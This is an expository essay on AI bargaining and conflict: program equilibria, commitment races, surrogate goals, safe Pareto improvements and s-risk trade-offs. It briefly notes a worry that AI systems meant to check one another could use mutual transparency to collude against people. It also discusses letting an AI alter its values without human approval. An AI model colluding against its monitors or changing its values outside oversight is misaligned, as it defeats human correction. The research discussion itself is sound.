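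Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, set out when research on such conflicts would be useful. They accept that agents who can disclose their secrets and make binding commitments would avoid some wars. However, adopting these methods may be risky for a system that is still competing for power, and some of the necessary proofs may take too much computation. The methods also don't help if two agents have already made incompatible commitments, or if one of them wants the conflict. In the first example, if A gained 0.2 from hurting B instead of losing 0.1 from the war, A would refuse any share below 0.8, while B would never concede more than 0.7.

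### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before acting. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this makes cooperation possible in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

In the game used earlier, mutual cooperation brings each player 3, mutual defection brings each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. If both players submit the same program, which cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects otherwise, both cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that a player who submits any other program will face a defector and get at most 1. Neither player gains by changing programs alone, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since a player gains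 nothing by cooperating with a program that always defects.

Copy-checking is fragile because one extra space in the code makes the programs defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, below some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Nobody can exploit this program as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

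When the program plays against its own copy, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. They can both cooperate because of Löb's theorem in logic. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The theorem then implies that a proof exists, and the programs find it if the length limit is high enough. By the same reasoning, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect ends up defecting against its own copy, even though it sounds friendlier.

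*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) offers a simpler program. It usually simulates how the other program would respond to it and does the same. With a small probability, it instead cooperates without checking, which stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If that probability is 1%, a player who always defects against it gets 5 in one game out of a hundred and 1 in the rest. That averages 1.04, compared with 3 from cooperating.

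Language models can already read simple strategic programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model was right 84% of the time even after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. In a second experiment, each model wrote a program after seeing its opponent's previous one. Models instructed to deceive did not score much better than their opponents.

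These were short scripts, whereas a large AI system's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret in this way. A rival would also have to be sure that the program it had read was the one that would run. Partial knowledge may still help, since programs in simulations by Duclaux and colleagues cooperated more when they had more information about each other. The researchers worry that AI systems meant to check one another's work could use the same information to collude against people.

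### Locking in a demand

The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, while a bargain usually has many. If the players act through programs that read each other's code, almost any of these outcomes can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets at least what it could secure alone, but this doesn't determine which outcome the players will choose.

Suppose A and B are dividing $100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it and pays $20, so fighting is worth $30 to each. If both stay flexible, they split the money evenly. But each can irrevocably commit to taking $60 before seeing what the other has done.

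| | B stays flexible | B demands $60 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A demands $60 | 60, 40 | 30, 30 |

This is a game of Chicken. Committing to the demand is profitable if the other player is flexible, because that player would rather take $40 than fight. In the equilibrium where both players randomise, each commits half the time, so they fight a quarter of the time.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that such situations give agents a reason to commit as early as possible. An agent is at a disadvantage if it learns of its rival's commitment before making its own, because it has to adapt to that commitment. This holds regardless of which agent committed first in time. An agent may therefore avoid studying its rival and commit while it still knows very little, although both agents would do better if they thought for longer first.

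Transparency can make the race to commit first better or worse. Clifton notes that a country under close observation would find it hard to build a doomsday device in secret, which makes it less likely that two countries will commit without knowing what the other has done. But transparency also makes commitments more useful, because a driver in a game of chicken has less reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it.

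### When fair-minded agents disagree about fairness

Agents can end up in conflict even if neither is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet years later, they go to war.

The two solutions are formal rules for dividing the gains from a deal. Suppose A and B have 100 units of energy to share and get nothing if they fight. Each unit is worth 1 to whoever uses it, but B has no use for more than 50.

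The Nash solution maximises the product of the two players' gains over what they would get from a conflict. An even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500, and every other split gives less. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both players the same fraction of the most they could gain. A could gain at most 100 and B at most 50, so A gets 66.7 and B gets 33.3, two thirds of their respective maximums.

Both rules are reasonable. A supporter of the Nash solution can say that the limit on B's needs is irrelevant, because it only rules out splits that nobody would have chosen. A supporter of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can answer that an even split would satisfy B completely and A only by half. If A commits to getting 66.7 units and B to getting 50, their demands add up to 116.7, more than the 100 available. They fight, each believing that the other's demand is unfair.

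The Center on Long-Term Risk reports a simple version of this failure in machine learning. It trained agents with LOLA, a method in which each agent takes account of how the other learns, and then paired agents from separate training runs. These pairs did well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but often did badly in a game in which two people want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Separate training had given the agents different habits for choosing between two acceptable outcomes. Rival companies might create the same problem by training their AI systems separately.

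### What could prevent these conflicts

Disclosure can prevent conflicts that arise from private information. If B could prove that a war would damage it by only 0.1, A would demand 0.7 instead of 0.9 and there would be no war. But if the damage would actually be 0.3, B would have a strong reason to forge the proof. Honest disclosure can also weaken the state that makes it, because revealing a secret weapon helps a rival prepare a defence.

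A mediator can hear both sides' secrets without passing them on. In the first example, a mediator who knew that A would accept 0.5 and B would accept 0.3 could propose a split that left both better off. But each side would get a better proposal by overstating its minimum. If both overstated it by 0.15, the minimums would add up to 1.1 and the mediator would find no deal.

Agreeing on bargaining rules helps when agents have conflicting ideas of fairness. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AI developers coordinate on the standards their systems will use. It also describes *collaborative game specification*, in which agents build a shared model of their situation, including the probabilities they assign to various secrets, and then use the model to reach an agreement. This method would also help when their beliefs conflict.

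A party can exploit such rules by manipulating their inputs. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, B could raise its share of the energy from 33.3 to 50 by hiding that it can't use more than 50. Under the Nash rule, A could arm itself so that a conflict would leave it with 20 units instead of none, raising its share from 50 to 60. Choosing the rule is also a bargaining problem, because each developer will prefer the one that favours its own system.

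A mandatory delay could slow a commitment race. Agents would announce their commitments but could revise them for, say, a month before they became binding. Two agents that had each demanded $60 would have time to back down. But an agent could exploit the delay by binding itself in secret beforehand, or by refusing to move until the last day in the hope that the other would yield, so the delay might only postpone the game of Chicken.

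A policy of refusing to give in can deter extortion. Suppose that an extortionist gains 10 if the victim gives in and loses 1 by carrying out the threat. The threat is worth making if the chance that the victim will give in is above one in eleven, so the victim can deter it only by being almost certain to refuse. The extortionist also has to know about the policy before committing to the threat. Otherwise, the refusal will not prevent the threat, and the victim will suffer the harm. An aggressive agent could abuse this policy by calling every request for a fair share a threat.

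A milder policy is to accept an unfair demand, but rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. If A demands 66.7 units and B considers 50 fair, B can accept slightly less than 75% of the time. A's expected payoff is then a little less than 50, so it has no reason to pretend to believe in a rule that favours it. If A's belief is sincere and it won't change its demand, the two will fight about a quarter of the time instead of always. Safe Pareto improvements, by contrast, are meant to make conflict less harmful when bargaining fails.

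### The link to astronomical suffering

The Center on Long-Term Risk believes that several agential s-risks are among the largest s-risks in expectation, and that making AI systems more cooperative is one of the most promising ways to reduce them. Its reason is that failed bargaining can cause suffering that nobody wanted. If an extortionist has committed to carrying out its threats and a compassionate victim has committed to never giving in, the extortionist will cause the suffering it threatened, even though both would have preferred a deal.

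Preventing such conflicts also matters to people who don't give suffering special weight, because a war between powerful AI systems could kill everyone or waste much of what civilisation could have achieved. The center adds that designers might be able to make an AI less prone to conflict even if they failed to give it the right goals in other respects.

This argument describes a plausible route to an s-risk but doesn't show that it is likely. In setting out its research, the center assumes that catastrophic conflict between AI systems is probable enough to worry about, and says that some very smart people disagree.

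The main doubt is whether a highly intelligent agent would make this mistake. Anyone can see what happens when two players both commit irrevocably to demanding $60, so a superintelligent AI should see it too. Kokotajlo replies that an agent faces pressure to commit early, before it has become wise, and that seeing the danger doesn't remove the advantage of committing first. Costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but he points out that people can't rewrite their own minds to make a threat irrevocable and usually have to worry about their reputation.

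*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 forum post, argued that an AI could resist a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thinks the proposed solution might keep a small overlap between two agents' demands from turning into a disaster.

Others would leave the problem to future AI systems, which should understand bargaining better than we do. The center agrees that they probably will understand it better, but people might lose control of AI before it can help. Even well-behaved early systems would have to bargain with each other over the design of their successors, and could lock in a mistake while doing so.

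Kokotajlo himself isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and the evidence so far comes from theory and very simple games. The case for doubt is strongest if AI systems can negotiate before any of them makes an irrevocable commitment, because both sides can then look for a rule they prefer to fighting. Intelligence offers less protection if rival developers build their systems in secret and fix their bargaining behaviour in advance, since the systems may already have incompatible commitments when they first meet.

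## Making carried-out threats less harmful

Two AI systems that have committed to incompatible demands can no longer avoid conflict by bargaining, but they may be able to limit the damage. An extortionist could carry out its threat by producing something worthless instead of creating suffering, and two states could accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The parties would have to arrange this in advance, without changing how often either side gives in.

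### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent already cared about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. To prepare for this, she changes her values so that she also cares intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across ever exists. Bob can now threaten to make such a sphere instead. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, she will be horrified, but he will have made a useless ball of platinum rather than killed her.

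Alice may still hand over her money, because a surrogate goal only reduces the harm from threats that someone carries out. She should give in to the new threats exactly as often as she gave in to the old ones. Suppose, as in the earlier example of extortion, that Bob gains 10 if she gives in and loses 1 if he carries out his threat. If she gives in to death threats 90% of the time, each is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9 to him. If she gives in to sphere threats only 80% of the time, each is worth 7.8, so he will go back to threatening her life. If she gives in to them 95% of the time, each is worth 9.45, so extorting her is more profitable than before.

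At exactly 90%, Bob has no reason to prefer either threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda suggests that the target can make him prefer the surrogate threat by making it slightly more attractive. If Bob loses 0.9 instead of 1 by making the sphere, threatening to make it is worth 8.91 to him. Suppose that Alice loses 10 by giving in and would lose 1,000 by being killed. She used to lose an average of 109 per threat and now loses 9 by her original standards, while Bob is slightly better off.

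Choosing a good surrogate goal is difficult. It should not interfere with the rest of Alice's life, and platinum spheres of that size almost never occur. It also has to be separate from her original goal, because if she had chosen "prevent murder", Bob could attack both goals with a single death threat. Baumann adds that it may be safer to set no upper limit on how much Alice can mind a sphere. If she minds larger spheres more, Bob can make a stronger threat with a larger sphere instead of adding a threat to her life. But if platinum becomes scarce, sphere threats may become so expensive that Bob returns to death threats. And if Alice's relatives also want her to live but have different surrogate goals, Bob may prefer a death threat because it puts pressure on the whole family at once.

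Bob also has to believe that Alice has changed. It is easier for her to announce the plan before the change, because afterwards she would rather keep quiet about spheres. If Bob thinks she is bluffing, he will threaten her life as before, and she will be no worse off than if she had done nothing. This problem may be easier to solve for an AI system, because its makers could build in the surrogate goal from the start and a rival might be able to inspect it.

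Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently thought of a similar idea, argued that it fails because the new values are unstable. Once Alice truly dreads the sphere, she has a reason to protect herself from sphere threats by replacing or removing that surrogate goal. Baumann replies that she could also commit to not changing her values again, but admits it is unclear how best to do this. An agent that chooses a policy for all situations in advance and then follows it avoids the problem, because it can treat sphere threats as serious without changing its values.

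### The dispute over the desert

A surrogate goal that works as intended is close to a *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI), which is a change to how players bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have bargained. It is "safe" because nobody has to predict how they would have bargained. Tossing a coin to settle a game of Chicken is not safe in this sense. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that a player who expects the other to swerve will refuse the coin toss, and a player who doesn't expect this may pretend to.

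*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country must decide whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. Each parliament leaves these decisions to a commission whose judgment it trusts more than its own. In the payoff matrix, Aliceland chooses the row, and the first number in each cell is its payoff.

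| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Army, refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| No army, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| No army, refrain | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The improvement takes four steps.

1. Against an armed rival, a country gets −5 without an army and at least −3 with one. Against an unarmed rival, it gets at most 2 without an army and 5 with one. Both commissions will therefore raise armies, which leaves the four cells at the top left. These form a game of Chicken in which two demands mean war.
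2. The parliaments tell their commissions to consider only the unarmed options, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as a war, at −3 each.
3. The commissions now face the same four pairs of payoffs under different names. If both would have demanded the desert with an army, both will now demand it without one.
4. When both demand it without armies, the countries really get 1 each, where a war would have given them −3. The other three outcomes are worth what they were before.

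Under the old instructions, in the equilibrium where both commissions randomise, each would have demanded the desert one time in four, so there would have been a war one time in sixteen. In that case, the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments can see that neither country can lose from the change even if they don't know how often there would have been a war.

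The instructions have to be public and binding, and each must take effect only if the other parliament gives the same one. Otherwise Aliceland could send an army against an unarmed neighbour and get a payoff of 5.

The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the rival does, and that removing such actions does not affect how they play. It also assumes that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if their actions can be paired so that multiplying each player's payoffs in one game by a positive number, and then adding a constant, gives that player's payoffs in the other. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) uses these assumptions to show that one version of Chicken is better for both players than another, without predicting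 how they would play either.

The assumption about dominated actions is hard to dispute for competent players. The assumption about structure is more doubtful for people, because a commission that knows nobody will die may be bolder than one facing a real war, even if it loses just as much pay. This second assumption fits software better, if the software really pursues only the payoffs its makers give it.

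### Token games

It is hard to prove that a commission really dreads a harmless clash as much as a war, and harder still if a head of state decides. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore relies on promises about actions, which outsiders can check afterwards. The players first play a *token game*, in which they write down their choices and reveal them simultaneously. These choices have no direct effect, but the players have agreed in advance what they will actually do after each combination.

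The 2026 paper adds payments between the players. Its main example is a game of Chicken in which the second player can also concede.

| | 2 dares | 2 swerves | 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The second player would never concede, because swerving is better whatever the first player does. But conceding gives a total payoff of 8, while no other outcome gives more than 6, and the players can share the extra 2. They agree on a token game in which every original payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5.

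| Token choices | Old payoffs | New payoffs | What the players actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| 1 dares, 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | 2 concedes and 1 pays 3 |
| 1 swerves, 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | 2 concedes and 1 pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 2 concedes and 1 pays 4 |

Neither player is worse off in any outcome. If both make the same choice, both gain. If only one dares, the one who swerves gains and the other still gets 5.

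The outcome when both players dare has to stay bad enough for them to play as they did before. They could give themselves 4 each in that case, but they don't, because daring would then carry no risk and both would do it. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each still dares one time in six, but a clash harms them less.

This method fails for the Chicken table at the start, which has no option to concede and no outcome with a total above 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outsider. The players always swerve in reality, then use payments to give themselves the original payoffs for their token choices. If both choose to dare, each must end up with −9, so together they owe the outsider the 6 they got by swerving plus another 18, for a total of 24. An outsider who expects each to dare one time in six should pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, for the right to collect. The players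 split that money whatever happens. But they must be able to pay out as much as they would lose in a crash, which is not realistic if a crash means a nuclear war.

To find out how often such improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, or 350,000 in all. The table combines the results for all sizes.

| Method | Games with an SPI | Games in which either player can gain |
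|---|---|---|
| Agree on a single outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Agree on a single outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Give delegates new goals, as in the desert | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Give delegates new goals, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game, with promises to destroy some of one's own payoff | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Token games with payments clearly do best, but in 71% of the games where they work, only one particular player can gain, and the other has no reason to refuse or to help. The method also assumes that players can transfer any amount without loss. The payoffs were random, whereas in real conflicts fighting is usually far worse than any deal, so the experiment is better evidence about which methods are more powerful than about how often they would prevent a disaster.

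### Programs that renegotiate

When several SPIs are available, the players may disagree about which to use. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld gave delegates new goals without payments, both players had the same favourite SPI in 97% of the games with an SPI. With token games and payments, they had different favourites in 63% of the games where either could gain. Such a disagreement could recreate the bargaining problem that the SPI was supposed to make less harmful.

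*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial solution for players who act through programs that can read each other's code. In the paper's scheduling game, two people's AI assistants must agree on a meeting time.

| What the assistants choose | First person gets | Second person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
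| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Each person might expect the other's assistant to give in to a firm demand. Both would then submit a program that always chooses their own favourite slot, and they would never meet.

A *renegotiation program* contains such a demand as its default and adds a second stage. It first checks whether the other program can renegotiate too. If so, it computes the outcome if both follow their defaults. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs specify the same improvement on it, they carry that out. Otherwise each follows its default. Here both programs could specify slot 3 as the replacement for any failure to agree, which would give each person 1 instead of 0 without weakening either person's opening demand.

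The same method could apply to much worse outcomes. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs negotiate over the values of their successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. With renegotiation programs, the AIs could keep both demands but replace the doomsday device with an ordinary struggle for control.

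The programs still have to select the same improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap that cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, players will prefer programs that guarantee each of them a minimum payoff. A player's minimum is their payoff in the efficient outcome that is worst for them, where an efficient outcome is one that allows no Pareto improvement. In the scheduling game, each person's minimum is 1. In the Chicken table at the start, each driver would get at least 1, the payoff from swerving while the other dares, even if both had insisted on daring. The conflict would therefore leave nobody worse off than if they had given in completely.

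A player can safely offer this much because a rival gains nothing by holding out for it. If the second driver can get 1 by simply swerving, a guaranteed 1 after a failed negotiation doesn't reward stubbornness, but a guaranteed 2 would. The proof covers only this minimum, and DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players can sometimes fail to get more.

The result depends on strong assumptions about beliefs. Each player must be certain that the others will not punish willingness to renegotiate, meaning that if no renegotiation takes place, they will treat a renegotiation program just as they would have treated its default. Each must also be certain that adding the minimum to their own list of acceptable outcomes will not lead the others to withdraw outcomes that would have been better for that player. The argument for this is that the addition gives the others nothing to exploit. But a rival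 might follow a crude rule such as "demand more from anyone who renegotiates", perhaps because it fears that studying its opponents closely would let them manipulate it. The proof also assumes that players choose their programs independently, can read one another's exactly, and include extra acceptable outcomes whenever doing so leaves them no worse off.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three researchers worked, now says that the paper's algorithm needs revision. The algorithm offers the minimum even to rivals that have become more aggressive, so rivals have little to lose by becoming more aggressive. Making the offer conditional seems to solve this problem, but the center has not yet formally confirmed that it does.

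### When cheaper conflict leads to higher demands

Players who expect little harm from conflict may demand more, just as people with fire insurance may take less care with candles. In the earlier example, two players divide $100, a fight costs each of them $20, and each can commit to demanding $60. In the equilibrium where both randomise, they fight a quarter of the time and get $45 each on average.

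Suppose the players find a way to fight that costs each of them only $8. If they keep making the same demands, their average payoff rises to $48. But each player now gets $42 from a fight and only $40 from giving in, so a player who takes this into account will demand $60 whatever the other does. Both will then fight every time and get $42, less than they averaged before they made fighting cheaper. The improvement is safe only if they keep bargaining as though a fight cost $20.

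A rival should therefore agree to an SPI only if its agreement won't lead the other side to raise its demands. The center describes two versions of this condition. *Participation independence* means that an agent makes the same demands as it would if the rival refused to take part. *Foreknowledge independence* means that it makes the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the rival would refuse.

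An agent can meet the first condition but fail the second. Suppose it expects the rival to take part in the SPI, so it decides to demand 60% instead of 50%, and then keeps that demand whether or not the rival takes part. The rival then loses nothing by taking part, but it already faces a higher demand because of the SPI.

The center links foreknowledge independence to Vojtěch Kovařík's objection that the usual framing of surrogate goals is unrealistic. In that framing, Alice adopts a surrogate goal and nothing else changes. A real developer might know for twenty years that its AI will have a surrogate goal, and Oesterheld worries that this knowledge could influence many earlier decisions, including how the developer trains its systems. The developer could make those decisions as if its AI would have no surrogate goal, but it would have difficulty proving this to a rival.

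Researchers have not settled whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. Participation independence is enough in DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, given their assumptions about beliefs. The argument for also requiring foreknowledge independence is that some rivals may refuse to take part. If an AI has raised its demands because it expected conflicts to be less harmful, it will have more of the fully harmful conflicts with those rivals.

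### Private information and the choice of default

People can design an SPI without predicting how a game will go, but they have to know the payoffs. In the dispute over the desert, each commission must fear an unarmed clash as much as a war. Suppose only Aliceland knows how much a war would hurt it, and it tells its commission to count a clash as a loss of 1 instead of 3. The commission will then demand the desert whenever it thinks the chance of a rival demand is below one half. With the true figure, it would do so only when that chance was below one quarter. Bobbesia can read the instruction but can't tell that the number is wrong.

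DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that everyone knows the payoffs. They think that earlier work on programs that disclose private information could extend their results, but they have not shown this. If players move in turn, an offer to renegotiate might also reveal that the first player is afraid of a fight, so a player who wanted to hide that fear might not make the offer.

Oesterheld has pointed out a more basic gap in the argument. An SPI that is better than the default may still be worse than something else a player could do. For example, Aliceland could publicly and irrevocably order its army to take the desert. If Bobbesia's commission responded by backing down, Aliceland would get 2, more than the 1 it gets from a harmless clash. Aliceland therefore needs a reason to compare the SPI only with leaving the decision to its commission.

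One reply is that an agent could adopt its surrogate goal first and only then consider aggressive commitments. If those commitments led to a conflict, the threats would already be aimed at something worthless. DiGiovanni and colleagues instead look for a change that improves on any programs the players might have chosen, including aggressive ones. If Aliceland wants to order an invasion, it can make that order the default of a renegotiation program. This removes the special role of the original default, but it works only under the paper's assumptions about what rivals believe.

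### What to settle before bargaining starts

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AIs would probably use SPIs without help, but worries that people or early AI systems could accidentally make this impossible. Its agenda suggests several precautions for a developer whose systems may one day bargain with powerful rivals.

The developer should probably settle on a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment. An AI that already has the goal wants to avoid the threats its demands might provoke, so it has no reason to inflate those demands. If the demands are set first, whoever sets them has a reason to inflate them, knowing that carried-out threats will target something they don't care about. The developer should also keep a record of how the system would bargain without an SPI, and find a way to let rivals verify that its demands have not risen. The agenda does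 not specify such a record, but without one a rival would have little to compare the demands with.

Unconditional commitments are the most obvious way for two sides to lose the option of replacing a fight with something less destructive. After a commitment race, neither side may have that option. An AI can avoid this by leaving room in any commitment for a change that makes both sides better off.

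Some safety rules could have the same effect. A developer might forbid its AI from changing its values without human approval, which is sensible in almost every situation. But if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal to make later conflicts less terrible. The center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone, and thinks this would add very little risk. The exception would need narrow wording, because an AI with bad values might describe any change it wanted as a surrogate goal.

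Measures that take less work include putting good explanations of SPIs into training data and giving developers a checklist of decisions that are hard to reverse. The center warns that even these could backfire if they made AIs so wary of commitments that they delayed the ones an SPI needs. It is also unsure when to act, because if an SPI is harder to arrange once one side has moved, waiting for better theory could mean losing the opportunity.

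The center's researchers have the informal impression that current language models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, though useful for some conceptual tasks. The center plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, overlook an SPI when one is clearly advisable, or treat disputed questions about SPIs as settled. It expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it doesn't know how well results from current models will apply to the systems that eventually do the bargaining.

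## When reducing one risk raises the other

A safe Pareto improvement leaves every bargainer at least as well off as before. Few plans for reducing catastrophic risk are sure to do that. Inspectors with access to every laboratory might stop someone from building a deadly virus, but a future dictator could use the same powers to find and crush any opposition.

### Three estimates for each plan

Analysts can find such conflicts by separately estimating how a plan changes the chance of extinction, the chance that a bad regime or set of values becomes permanent, and the chance of astronomical suffering. If one estimate falls and another rises, the plan trades one risk for another. A single figure for existential risk can hide this trade because it combines the first two risks and may leave out suffering.

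The directions in this table are rough guesses.

| Plan | Extinction | Lock-in | Astronomical suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build self-sufficient shelters | Lower | Little change | Slightly higher, as more futures include space settlement |
| Keep sadists out of high office | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Watch everyone to prevent bioterrorism | Lower | Higher | Higher, if a cruel ruler takes over the system |
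| Make AI obey its owners reliably | Lower | Higher, if the owners seize power | Depends on the owners |
| Halt AI development for decades | Lower | Higher, if enforcement needs a very powerful authority | Unclear |

A plan that reduces one risk but raises the other needs a safeguard against the risk it raises, but the conflict isn't a reason to reject the plan. Barnett and Scher's research agenda for MIRI, for example, includes the questions of how to avoid lock-in or authoritarianism and how little intervention in other countries would be enough to keep the world stable.

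The probability of astronomical suffering is easier to estimate in two parts. Let *s* be the probability that civilisation survives, and *q* the probability that a surviving civilisation causes astronomical suffering. If an extinct civilisation causes none, the overall probability is *s* × *q*. With *s* at 80% and *q* at 5%, the overall probability is 4%. A plan that only raises *s* to 82% increases it to 4.1%. If the plan also makes the survivors more peaceful, so that *q* falls below about 4.9%, the overall probability drops below 4%. This formula doesn't work for AI, which could cause suffering even after human extinction.

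### Why moral views rank plans differently

Humanity's survival makes both very good and terrible futures possible. Althaus and Gloor compared reducing extinction risk to buying more tickets in a lottery whose outcomes include astronomical suffering. Whether reducing extinction risk is worthwhile on this view depends on how likely the bad outcomes are and how much weight one gives to suffering.

Suppose civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving and that, if it does, it will contain 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering on average. One plan raises the chance of survival to 82%. Another leaves that chance unchanged but prevents a tenth of the suffering. The table shows what each plan is worth to people who count a unit of suffering as 1, 10 or 100 times as important as a unit of happiness.

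| Weight on suffering | Raise survival to 82% | Prevent a tenth of the suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 100 | −8 | 40 |

Someone who gives suffering a weight of 10 would support both plans but fund the second first. With these numbers, only people who give it a weight above 20 think the first plan does harm. Everyone thinks the second plan does some good.

The conflict is also smaller than it looks for disasters such as nuclear war, because most of them would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. Suppose nine in ten such disasters merely delay the settlement of space. Preventing one would then usually affect which civilisation settles space rather than whether any does. If today's civilisation has a 5% chance of causing astronomical suffering, preventing the disaster lowers the overall risk if the rebuilt civilisation's chance would be above about 5.6%. It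 might well be higher, since survivors of a collapse could be more violent and less willing to trust each other. But a slower recovery could also spread power more evenly and make an arms race less likely, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

AI differs from other extinction risks because an AI that killed everyone would probably still spread through space to gather resources. Human extinction would then not prevent astronomical suffering, so people with suffering-focused views have strong reasons to want AI to be safe. They also worry more than others about near misses, so they tend to prefer AI systems that people can correct or switch off.

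A common reply to suffering-focused views is that humanity should survive first and answer the moral question later, when people will know more. If our descendants conclude that colonising space would cause too much suffering, they can stay on Earth. This argument from option value is incomplete, because descendants who are wise, compassionate and in control would probably avoid the worst outcomes anyway, and most of the danger comes from futures in which such people have no power. Option value still matters somewhat, because even a fairly wise civilisation might discover a consideration nobody has thought of yet.

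### Where the two aims coincide

If 99% of people in some future live well and 1% live in misery, almost every moral view favours helping the 1%. Only a few views favour preventing that whole future to avoid the misery. People who disagree about survival can therefore cooperate on measures that target the suffering directly.

Preventing conflict between powerful AI systems and keeping malevolent people out of power reduce both existential risks and risks of astronomical suffering, because each makes catastrophic war and deliberate cruelty less likely. Slowing an AI race can also reduce both by giving people more time to find ordinary failures and near misses, provided that whoever enforces the slowdown doesn't become a tyrant.

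### The vulnerable world

The hardest case for institutions is a technology that lets almost anyone cause mass destruction. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

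Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the research would have failed, because students could have worked out the secret, and confiscating all the world's glass would have been hopeless. Real nuclear bombs need material that is hard to produce, which he considers a matter of luck.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly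 harmed them.

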